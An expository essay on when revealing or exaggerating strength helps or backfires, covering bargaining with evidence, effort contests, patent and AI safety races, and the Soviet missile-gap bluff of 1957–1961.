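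### When the receiver would exploit the proof

If the receiver knows exactly how strong the sender is, it also knows the smallest offer the sender will accept. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, a strong sender that proves its strength is offered 60, which is exactly what war is worth to it, so it gains nothing by settling instead of fighting.

Being able to show proof can even leave the sender worse off. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 70% chance that the sender is strong, and offers everyone 60 to be safe. If strong senders then show proof, which costs them nothing, the receiver can infer that silent senders are weak and offers them only 30. Strong senders still get 60, so the sender's average falls from 60 to 51. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games of this kind, where the sender does not favour an outcome in which the receiver knows everything. It finds that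 in some equilibria the sender does worse than if it had no evidence to disclose, though in others it does as well as if it could commit in advance to a disclosure rule.

The danger is greater if the evidence also shows the receiver how to harm the sender. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country with a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to assess its army would also learn which place.

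Suppose a surprise attack on the right place would gain the receiver 5 and cost the sender 15, while an attack on the wrong place would cost the receiver 10. The receiver would not attack if it had to guess the place. It thinks the sender is equally likely to be strong or weak and, as before, gambles on an offer of 30. A strong sender fights and gets 60 on average. If the strong sender let inspectors in, the receiver would offer 60 but then attack the weak point, leaving the sender with 45. So the strong sender keeps the inspectors out and goes to war, although proof that could have prevented the war was available.

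The simplest remedy is for the country to prove its strength while keeping its weak point hidden. DiGiovanni and Clifton's earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), shows that if the country could do this, ordinary disclosure would be enough for peace.

When the secrets cannot be separated, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side make a commitment that depends on the other's. The sender commits to opening everything to inspection if, and only if, the receiver is committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering, say, 65 to a strong sender and 35 to a weak one. The receiver commits to this if the sender is committed to disclosing everything and accepting the offer. The two sides then avoid a fight, and a strong sender gets 65 instead of 60, a weak one gets 35 instead of 30, and the receiver averages 50 instead of 45.

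A weak sender would still prefer the 65, but it lacks the evidence needed to get it. This is why the scheme can succeed even though Fey and Ramsay found that no bargaining procedure could guarantee peace between sides that could not prove their strength.

DiGiovanni and Clifton show that commitments of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it. If a player submits a different commitment, the others share their information only with each other and use it to punish that player.

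If each side waits for the other to commit first, neither may ever commit. Computer programs can avoid this problem if they can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz described such a program for the prisoner's dilemma in 2004. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so it defects even against a program that behaves exactly the same way but is written differently.

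DiGiovanni and Clifton's program instead simulates the other program to check whether it would disclose and cooperate. The other program may be simulating it in turn, so each program has a small chance of cooperating without checking, which keeps the simulations from going on forever. As a result, a program that cheats sometimes receives cooperation anyway. If the chance is 1%, their formula limits the gain from cheating to about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

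Reading a program's code might expose the secrets it was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the private information. Alternatively, two AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other in full and report only what the commitments allowed. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton also mention secure multi-party computation as a possible aid.

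The model removes the fear of exploitation by assuming that the receiver can bind itself not to exploit what it learns, which is the kind of promise Patell and Guest found so hard to make believable. Each side must also be sure that the code it has read is the code that will run, and both must settle on the same division of the gains. Separately developed AI systems might not be able to understand each other's commitments at all. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and ability to commit, and they offer the model as an ideal to work towards.

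### Proof of strength is not proof of intent

A program's code may show both what it can do and what it will do. Governments have no comparable evidence of their intentions. Inspectors can count a state's missiles, but a state that wants them for defence may own the same ones as a state that plans to attack.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the sender is hostile, and expects the sender's strength to be about 50. The sender then proves that its strength is 80. If a hostile sender would have shown the same evidence as a peaceful one, the rival should still put the chance of hostility at 20%. The rival has learned only that the sender would be a much more dangerous enemy than expected.

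## Predicting how a rival responds to revealed strength

A rival that learns how strong the sender is may give up or try harder. A tennis player facing the world champion might save her energy for the next tournament, while one facing an equal will practise all week. So before a sender shows proof of its strength, it needs to know how that strength compares with the rival's and what the rival already believes.

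### A contest of effort

Economists often study this problem with the lottery contest, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the sender puts in effort *x* and the rival puts in *y*, the sender wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), so the side that tries harder can still lose.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, and each unit of effort costs the rival 1 and the sender *c*. A strong sender has a low *c*. More effort raises the rival's chance of winning at the rate *x*/(*x* + *y*)², so the rival adds effort until that rate falls to 1. The sender adds effort until *y*/(*x* + *y*)² falls to *c*. Dividing the second condition by the first gives *y* = *cx*, and putting this back into the first gives

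rival's effort = *c*/(1 + *c*)².

The sender wins with probability 1/(1 + *c*) and is left with 1/(1 + *c*)² after paying for its effort.

| Sender's unit cost | Rival's effort | Sender's chance of winning | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 91% | 0.826 |
| 0.8 | 0.247 | 56% | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1.25 | 0.247 | 44% | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 9% | 0.008 |

The rival tries hardest against a sender of equal strength. Most of its effort would be wasted against a sender ten times as strong, and it can beat one a tenth as strong without much effort.

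The effect of proof therefore depends on what the rival already believed. A rival that wrongly thought the sender's cost was 5 would put in 0.14. Proof that the cost is 1 would raise this to 0.25, but proof that it is 0.1 would lower it to 0.08.

### Being better is not enough

Now suppose the rival knows only that the sender's unit cost, *c*, is either 0.8 or 0.1, with equal probability. The sender is stronger than the rival in both cases. The rival has to choose one level of effort for both, and its best choice is ((average √*c*)/(1 + average *c*))², which is (0.605/1.45)², or 0.174.

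| | Sender's cost is 0.8 | Sender's cost is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's effort if it cannot tell | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Rival's effort if it knows | 0.247 | 0.083 |
| Sender's payoff if the rival cannot tell | 0.393 | 0.753 |
| Sender's payoff if the rival knows | 0.309 | 0.826 |

Being identified helps a sender with a cost of 0.1 because the rival nearly gives up. It hurts a sender with a cost of 0.8, even though that sender is the better contestant, because the rival learns that the contest is close.

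Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2018), in *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, describe a "Law of Exceptionalism", which says that being better than one's rivals is not enough reason to reveal one's strength. In their example, the best high school swimmers will race against a mystery swimmer. If he is Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion long past his prime, he should keep his identity secret, because the others would train harder if they knew, but if he is Michael Phelps, he should leak his name to the press.

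In one model, a newcomer of unknown talent competes with an incumbent whose talent everyone knows, and can reveal its own talent beforehand through a costly display. Suppose there are only two possible newcomers and the incumbent's unit cost is 1. The abler newcomer then makes the display only if its own unit cost is below 1 divided by the other's. If the less able newcomer's cost is 1.6, for example, the abler one's must be below 0.625. At a cost of 0.8, the abler newcomer would be better than the incumbent, but revealing this would be counterproductive because the incumbent would put slightly more effort into competing against it (0.247) than against the less able newcomer (0.237).

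Denter and colleagues find that when talent can take any value in a range, newcomers show off only if their talent exceeds a cutoff well above the incumbent's. The rest lie low, including some who are more talented than the incumbent. If the incumbent is talented enough, no newcomer shows off.

The display has to be costly because the rival would not believe words alone. In the example, the weaker type, with a cost of 0.8, could earn 0.552 by passing for the stronger type, with a cost of 0.1. If each unit of display costs a sender as much as a unit of effort, as Denter and colleagues assume, the stronger type has to display about 0.30 units to rule out imitation. That costs it 0.03 and would cost the weaker type 0.24. The stronger type is left with 0.796, more than the 0.753 it gets when the rival can't tell which type it faces.

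### What silence gives away

Once the rival expects the stronger type to reveal its strength, it infers that a silent sender is the weaker type. It raises its effort against a silent sender from 0.174 to 0.247, and that sender's payoff falls from 0.393 to 0.309. The weaker sender can't prevent this, because proving its actual strength would only confirm the rival's inference.

A silent sender is better off if weaker types are silent too. Suppose we add a type with a cost of 2, as common as each of the others. After the strongest type has revealed itself, the rival puts 0.231 into the contest against a silent sender, and a sender with a cost of 0.8 earns 0.325. This sender is the strongest of those still silent, so in the unravelling described earlier it would speak next. Here it stays silent because proving its cost would reduce its payoff to 0.309. The weakest type would like to be identified,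 since the rival would then put in slightly less, but weakness is hard to prove.

The rival also benefits when the strongest type reveals itself. With only the two original types, the rival's average payoff rises from 0.078 to 0.103, because it puts less effort into a contest it will probably lose and more into one it might win. Denter and colleagues find that the two sides always agree about when the newcomer should show off. A teacher or employer who wants everyone to work hard may disagree, because average total effort in the contest falls from 0.89 to 0.73.

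The result is less simple when both sides' strengths are secret. *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types* (Serena, 2021) studies an organiser who can reveal both strengths or neither. Revealing them raises total effort if strong contestants are more common than weak ones, and lowers it if they are less common. When most contestants are strong and strengths stay secret, a weak contestant expects to face a strong opponent who is preparing for an equal fight. This discourages the weak contestant more than facing a strong opponent who knew it was weak. An organiser who wanted to reduce total effort would therefore reveal neither strength when strong contestants are more common.

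### Announcing a breakthrough

In a research race, a firm may announce progress in the hope that its rival will quit. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) finds that announcing progress is worthwhile only if research is costly and the rival has not already announced its own breakthrough.

Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth 100. Winning requires two breakthroughs, and each firm makes one a year on average for as long as it spends 36 a year on research. A rival that is one breakthrough behind must make two before the leader makes one, so it has a one in four chance of winning. The race would last nine months on average, so the rival would expect to win 25 but spend 27, and it should quit. If neither firm has made a breakthrough, the race would last 15 months on average, and the rival would expect to gain 50 − 45 = 5. A rival that thinks these two situations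 equally likely expects to gain 1.5 on average, so it carries on. The leader can make it quit by announcing its breakthrough.

If research cost only 10 a year, a rival one breakthrough behind would expect 25 − 7.5 = 17.5 and would stay in the race, so the announcement would achieve nothing. The same would be true if the rival had also made a breakthrough, because the firms would then be level with one step to go.

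An announcement can bring in a rival that would otherwise have stayed out, because it shows that the problem can be solved. Suppose the prize is worth 100, trying costs the rival 20, and the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the problem has a solution. If it has an even chance of winning when a solution exists, it expects to win 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, so it doesn't try. If another firm announces real progress, the rival's chance of winning may fall to one in four, but it now knows the problem can be solved, so it expects to win 25 and joins. If the announcement revealed a lead so large that the rival's chance was only one in eight, it would expect 12.5 and stay out.

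Two papers from 2026 study when such announcements deter rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that Kocourek and Kováč work out when news of progress persuades a rival to stop its research. Shao and colleagues study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the announcing firm's lead has widened. They find that firms disclose these milestones when the deterrent effect is stronger. By contrast, Ding models safety warnings that reveal progress and assumes that the rival can still overcome the lead, so good news about the leader makes the rival speed up.

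Ding also gives a recent example of news attracting a competitor. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumours may have shown that a solution was within reach, or that someone else was about to solve it first, and either would have been a reason to hurry.

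### Races that trade safety for speed

So far, extra effort has burdened only the side that makes it. In some races a competitor can also go faster by taking fewer precautions, which endangers everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in a disaster for all. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team succeeds. Enmity ranges from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

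Armstrong and colleagues compare three information settings. Suppose there are two teams, the enmity is 0.9 and the maximum capability is 1.44.

**Public knowledge.** When both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them determines safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.45. If the leader took full precautions, the other team could win with a safety level just below 0.55, which is much better for that team than the 0.1 it would get from the leader's success. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.5. The other team could then win only with a safety level below 0.05, and it can get 0.05 by letting the leader win. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At the same enmity, a gap of 0.09 would lower the leader's safety to 0.1.

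Under private knowledge, each team knows only its own capability and chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1.9 (1 plus the enmity). A team with a capability of 1.44 chooses 0.76, and one with a capability of 0.38 chooses 0.2. The risk is high only when both teams are weak, because otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins.

**No knowledge.** When teams don't know even their own capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 0.8.

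The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | No knowledge | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the first row and much more dangerous in the last. When capabilities vary widely, two teams are rarely close in capability, but it is even rarer for both to be near the bottom of the range.

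In this kind of race, even a team with the highest possible capability may not want every team's capability to be public. It would prefer public knowledge in the first row, where its average payoff would be 0.75 instead of 0.67, but secrecy in the second, where public knowledge would lower its payoff from 0.76 to 0.69.

### When luck plays a part

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call capability minus safety a state's performance, and its chance of winning depends on its lead in performance, *d*:

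chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)).

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners brings a greater advantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risk for the middle row of the table. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6.

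Luck matters most to rivals that know they are level. Without luck, either could turn a tie into certain victory by cutting its safety very slightly, so both cut it to zero. With luck, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a level rival's chance of winning by only *m*/4 percentage points, where *m* is decisiveness, or 1.5 points when decisiveness is 6. Each therefore chooses a safety level of 2/(0.9*m*), up to a maximum of 1. That is 0.11 when decisiveness is 20, 0.37 when it is 6 and 0.74 when it is 3.

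A state that doesn't know its rival's capability responds less to luck. The rival could be anywhere in the range, so a slightly better performance would beat only a few more of the possible rivals. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by about 1.5 percentage points even without luck, and a little luck hardly changes this. So as decisiveness falls, safety rises much faster under public knowledge than under private knowledge, and public knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness is below 6.

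This example only weakly supports secrecy, even in highly decisive races. As luck disappears, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, where the two risks are almost identical for this example. The argument for secrecy is much stronger when capabilities vary as widely as in the last row of the table.

### Sputnik and South Africa's bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. Their example of a close race with public knowledge is the competition to launch a satellite. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the American programme urgent. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958.

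This is good evidence that a public demonstration can make a close rival hurry. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a failed satellite launch isn't a disaster for every country. The account also shows only that people hurried, not that they took fewer precautions. The lottery contest would explain the American reaction equally well, since the American government had thought its rival was behind and learned from Sputnik that the two were at least level.

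South Africa's nuclear programme is their example of a close race with private knowledge. The country worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, had its first one by 1979 and built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it, but no rival started a programme in response.

Secrecy probably helped South Africa avoid a stronger reaction, but it had no obvious close competitor. The superpowers were far ahead of it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say that its rivals did not know how far behind they were. South Africa chose secrecy mainly because it feared isolation or retaliation, rather than because it feared that a rival would speed up.

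Their two other cases involve a wide gap. Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and choose not to race, including Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build a bomb. The missile race of the late 1950s was dangerous, they argue, because the United States wrongly believed it was behind and couldn't check. The satellite race involved the same two countries in overlapping years, so it is difficult to tell which American decisions were due to Sputnik and which to fears about missiles.

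The development of the atomic bomb fits the prediction that states take more risks when they think a race is decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of success, and the United States went on to spend heavily to build the bomb quickly, even though the physicist Edward Teller feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway. Einstein said later that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, so he, at least, might have been less eager to race if he had known how far behind the rival was.

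### Seeing whether a rival is holding back

In the models above, each side chooses its effort or safety once. In a longer race, each side can watch the other and respond, which gives openness another use.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than a firm can go. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means advancing only as fast as safety research. Each firm holds back from racing because its rival would race too if it found out.

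The threat is weaker if firms discover each other's progress late. In one version of the model, each firm sees its rival's new technology only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that starts racing can build a lead before the other reacts, and keeps that lead once both are racing.

Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 15% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. The firms discount future profits at 10% a year, safety research moves at half their top speed, and getting ahead of safety research carries a 3% annual risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give pacing a value of 13.3 times a year's profits. Starting to race is worth 12.5 times a year's profits if the rival notices at once and 13.7 times if the rival takes two years to notice, so pacing can last only if the rival would notice within about 16 months.

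If the annual risk were below 2.5%, the firms would race even with no lag. At 5%, they could pace themselves with a lag of up to eight years, and at 7.5% or more they could do so whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a firm's internal progress could shorten the lag. This would make restraint possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium whatever the lag.

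*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, finds that faster news can make things worse. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each firm would like to stop if its rival did. News that a firm has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

When each firm fears that its rival is a type that will never stop, the firms can agree to stop together on a set date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" because faster news affects these two approaches differently. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also makes breaking an agreement to stop together more tempting, because a firm can carry on until it sees that its rival has stopped. In one example,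 each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. Stopping together is possible if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive, and stopping first is worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.56. Between these figures, neither approach works and both firms race until disaster.

### Why the models disagree about openness

The models that favour openness usually rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that proof will show a wide gap, as when Phelps leaks his name or a firm announces a lead that its rival can't overcome. The weaker side then saves its effort. The second is that each side can see what the other is doing and respond in time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

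The case against openness comes from models in which proof may show that the rivals are close, a small lead is likely to decide the race, and each side acts only once. High enmity adds to the danger because a team that hates losing is less willing to let a safer team win. If the rival did not already know that success was possible, an announcement may also create a competitor.

Rivals that know each other's strength can still end up taking too few precautions if they can't see each other's behaviour. One example from Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model has two equally capable rivals, with an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 6. If each knows the other's capability but not its safety level, both choose a safety level of 0.37 and expect a payoff of 0.20. They would each get 0.55 if both took full precautions, but either could then get 0.64 by secretly cutting its safety to 0.8.

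If each rival could see the other's safety level and match any cut before the race ended, a rival that cut its safety to 0.8 would get only 0.44, so full precautions would be stable. The rivals would know as much about each other's strength as before. Inspectors could make it safe for both to slow down by reporting the rivals' precautions as well as their capabilities. Reporting capabilities alone could leave both at a safety level of 0.37.

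## How overstated strength backfires

A sender with no real lead to announce may be tempted to invent one. In the lottery contest, this usually makes things worse. Suppose each unit of effort costs the sender 4 and the rival 1, so the sender is only a quarter as strong. If the rival puts in effort *y*, the sender's best reply leaves it with (1 − √(4*y*))². The rival sets *y* according to what it thinks the sender's cost is:

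| Sender's unit cost, as the rival sees it | Rival's effort | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the truth) | 0.160 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.003 |
| 1 (an equal) | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.18 |

If a weak sender convinces its rival that they are equally strong, the rival tries so hard that the sender does best not to compete. The lie helps the sender only if the rival believes the sender is more than four times as strong as the rival. At exactly four times, the sender does as well as it would have by telling the truth, and below that it does worse.

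Overstating strength may prompt a rival to make extra effort or, if it can, to attack before the claimed strength arrives. A rival that discovers the lie may also doubt the sender's later claims even when they are true. The Soviet Union ran all these risks when it exaggerated its missile force between 1957 and 1961.

### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957, the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the first two Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. These were real achievements, but they did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the world to think it had many. In an interview reported in Time's *Russia*, he said that Soviet missiles could not be stopped and challenged the United States to a "peaceful rocket contest". In January 1959 he told a party congress that production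 of ICBMs had started, according to the Press's *Production Of Rockets* (1959).

Khrushchev also bragged that Soviet factories "were turning out missiles like sausages". He explained to his son that the number of missiles wasn't so important, as long as Americans believed in Soviet power, and Greg Thielmann recounts both remarks in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet Union put its first ICBM on duty in January 1960 and had two by the end of that year. The United States had its first in September 1959 and had at least as many as the Soviet Union throughout the bluff.

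Khrushchev had a reason to bluff, which the historian Tim Naftali described at the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In late 1959, Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumers and put his military investment into missiles that would take years to develop. He knew the Soviet Union would be behind in the meantime, and he feared the United States would take advantage.

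American analysts had few ways to check. They had no satellite pictures until August 1960, and spy planes covered only part of the country. Until January 1960, the forecasts they gave Congress were of what the Soviet Union could build, not of what it probably would build. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), which the State Department later published, they finally had much better evidence and cut their figure sharply. The table compares that estimate and the earlier ones Thielmann reports with the true numbers:

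| Date of estimate | Period it covered | CIA or majority view | Air Force view | Soviet ICBMs deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 500 | 2 |
| Early 1960 | End of 1960 | 36 | Higher | 2 |
| Early 1960 | Mid-1961 | 100 | Higher | 4 |
| September 1961 | Mid to late 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 4 |

John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. His secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara* that it took him about three weeks in office to find that the gap was in America's favour.

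The United States built up its forces anyway. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended raising the number of ICBMs and submarine-launched Polaris missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,479 in 1965. The Air Force and Navy wanted almost twice as many as McNamara did by 1967. These missiles carried 144 warheads in 1961 and 1,670 in 1965, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States*. An American intelligence estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force for mid-1965 at 250 to 350 ICBM launchers.

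### How much of the build-up did the bluff cause?

Naftali thinks Khrushchev did not understand that his bluffing encouraged the United States to make the balance worse for him. The lottery contest suggests that the bluff was poorly judged because a rival that believes it is somewhat behind but able to catch up has a strong reason to try hard. As the CIA noted, Khrushchev claimed a substantial lead in missiles in a January 1960 speech but said that the West "may sooner or later draw even with us."

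But there is good reason to doubt that Khrushchev's bluff was the main cause of the alarm. The alarm began with real events, since the CIA (1975) dates the controversy from an intelligence estimate that the missile test and the Sputniks had prompted. CIA forecasts for 1960 also fell from 100 missiles to 36 while Khrushchev was boasting about production, so the analysts were not simply taking his word.

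The timing also counts against it, because McNamara already knew that the United States was ahead when he proposed the larger force. The National Security Archive's copy of his paper, *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), is dated 23 September 1961, two days after the new estimate. Even his own, slightly older figure for the Soviet force was only 25 to 50 launchers.

McNamara was planning for what the Soviet Union might have later. He expected it to have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964, but he said his plan would give the United States about 850, enough to match the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast. In December 1962 he told Kennedy that his approach was to take the estimated requirement "and double it and buy it", according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). He later said he had set the number of Minuteman missiles, the main American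 ICBM, at 1,000 based on what the Soviet Union could build in seven years. The Soviet Union built fewer, and the United States ended up with more than it needed.

A boast can influence a planner like this even if the planner doesn't believe it, because it makes the worst case harder to rule out. Aggressive behaviour can have the same effect. When the Air Force disagreed with the September 1961 estimate, one of its four stated reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability."

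The bluff may also have backfired through its effect on American voters. According to *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, most of the president's advisers thought the proposed forces were larger than military needs could justify. They also warned that the public seemed to believe security required ever more missiles, and that changing this attitude might take a major effort. Four years of Soviet boasting had presumably helped create that belief, as had Sputnik, Air Force leaks and Kennedy's own campaign.

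Nobody can know what force the United States would have built if Khrushchev had kept quiet, but his bluff probably contributed to its buildup. Soviet secrecy may have mattered more, because planners who could not count Soviet missiles would have had to allow for a large number whatever he said.

The harm continued after 1965. McNamara came to believe that America's excess of missiles had led the Soviets to begin a massive build-up of their own. A rival could react the same way in a race that trades safety for speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Stafford and others, note that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so increase the risk of a disaster.

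### Attacking before the strength arrives

A rival that expects the sender to become much stronger may prefer to fight now. In the earlier example, the prize is 100, war costs each side 10, and the sender wins 40% of the time. Suppose 10 of the prize comes this year and 90 in later years, and a war now would settle who gets all of it. The rival expects 60 − 10 = 50 from such a war.

If the sender's strength won't change, the rival does better by waiting than by attacking. The sender can let it have this year's 10, and if the two later divide the other 90 according to their strength, the rival gets another 54, for a total of 64. But if a new weapon will raise the sender's chance of winning to 70%, the rival's later share falls to 27 and its total to 37, so it attacks.

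The sender would promise the rival a bigger share later to avoid this war, but once the sender had the weapon, it would have no reason to keep the promise. Robert Powell analysed this problem in 2006. Patell and Guest cite his work as the standard example of how a shift in power can make bargaining fail even when both sides know everything about each other.

Now suppose the weapon does not exist and the sender only claims to be building it. If the rival believes the claim, it attacks, and the sender gets 40 − 10 = 30. The sender could have had a peaceful share of 40 by telling the truth. If it had instead convinced the rival that it already had the weapon, the rival would have expected only 30 − 10 = 20 from war, so it would have settled for a share of 30 and left the sender 70. Both lies exaggerate the sender's strength by the same amount, but only the claim about future strength gives the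 rival a reason to attack before the sender grows stronger.

The rival may attack without being sure that the weapon is coming. If it puts the probability at *r*, it expects 64 − 27*r* from waiting, so it attacks when *r* is above about 52%. If it lost only 2 by attacking instead of 10, it would attack when *r* is above about 22%. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro similarly concluded in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that when a state can hide whether it is arming, a rival may attack without proof, and that more effective attacks are more likely to hit a state that was not arming.

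*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds the element of time. It models one state that may be developing nuclear weapons and another that gets imperfect information about its progress. Without a deal, the observer keeps watching and attacks only when the weapon seems imminent, so the most dangerous boast is that the weapon is nearly ready. In the example above, the rival would wait if it saw a 10% chance of the weapon arriving before it could look again, but would attack if it saw a 60% chance.

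Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of the historical dealings between states seeking nuclear weapons and their potential attackers. This supports the idea that a state is more likely to be attacked when it appears to be making progress. It is only indirect evidence about boasting, since intelligence agencies use much more than a government's claims about itself.

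Khrushchev talked about growing missile production without provoking an attack. One likely reason is that the Soviet Union could already do terrible damage. By the September 1961 estimate, it had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe, as well as bombers and missile submarines that threatened the United States. In the example, if attacking reduced the rival's payoff by 30 instead of 10, the rival would expect only 30 from war and would wait even if it were certain that the weapon was coming. Boasting about a new weapon is too risky for a sender that has nothing to retaliate with until the weapon arrives.

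Patell and Guest fear an attack of this kind over American AI. A 2025 study by Xiao, which they quote, found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, to American state power. An AI company, like a government, could therefore alarm a rival state by exaggerating what its next system will do, even if the claim was meant for other people. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is.

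### After the bluff is exposed

On 21 October 1961, the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States did not need to take "Kremlin boasts" at face value, according to Realtime 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman*. He said that an attack that led the United States to use its nuclear forces would be an act of self-destruction. Gilpatric later told WGBH, an American broadcaster, that the administration wanted to reassure its allies and show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak.

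The speech deprived Khrushchev of a bargaining tool, but it did not make him back down. Naftali, drawing on Soviet records, says Khrushchev told his colleagues that war was now possible and decided to frighten the United States by putting pressure on it around the world. In Naftali's view, the result was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If he is right, calling a bluff can be dangerous for the receiver too, especially in public. The Kennedys had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no sign that anyone suggested using it to call the bluff.

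A sender caught bluffing should also lose some credibility, but the Americans were slow to apply this to the Soviet Union. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet Union had flown the same bombers past foreign observers repeatedly to make its fleet look larger. American intelligence came to expect 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. The CIA then showed that Soviet factories could not be producing anything close to that many. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who spoke on the same panel as Naftali, said that many analysts concluded the Soviet Union must be building missiles instead, and applied the estimate of 500 to missiles.

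Soviet boasts could still do harm after Gilpatric's speech. About three weeks later, Kennedy's advisers reviewed a proposal by McNamara to spend $3.6 billion on missile defences for six cities. One of his reasons was that the United States would be unable to refute future Soviet claims to have a working defence, and the system would help to counter them. The advisers were not much impressed by this argument, but it shows that a claim nobody can check may provoke a response even when the sender has just been caught in a lie.

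In January 1963 Khrushchev made a far more modest claim, that the Soviet Union had set up 80 or perhaps 120 missiles outside Cuba, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev talks tough*. American intelligence had forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers for the middle of that year, so his figure may have been close to the truth. It probably mattered little whether anyone believed him, because the Americans could now count launchers from space. Losing a reputation for honesty does the most harm when the receiver has no evidence except the sender's word.

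### When a bluff pays

Some overstatements succeed. Naftali points out that Hitler's own generals opposed his early moves and that Germany might not have gone into some countries if other powers had shown the slightest resistance. Those powers had to decide quickly whether to fight, and by the time they could have checked Germany's strength, it had what it wanted. Khrushchev's bluff, by contrast, gave the Americans years to respond.

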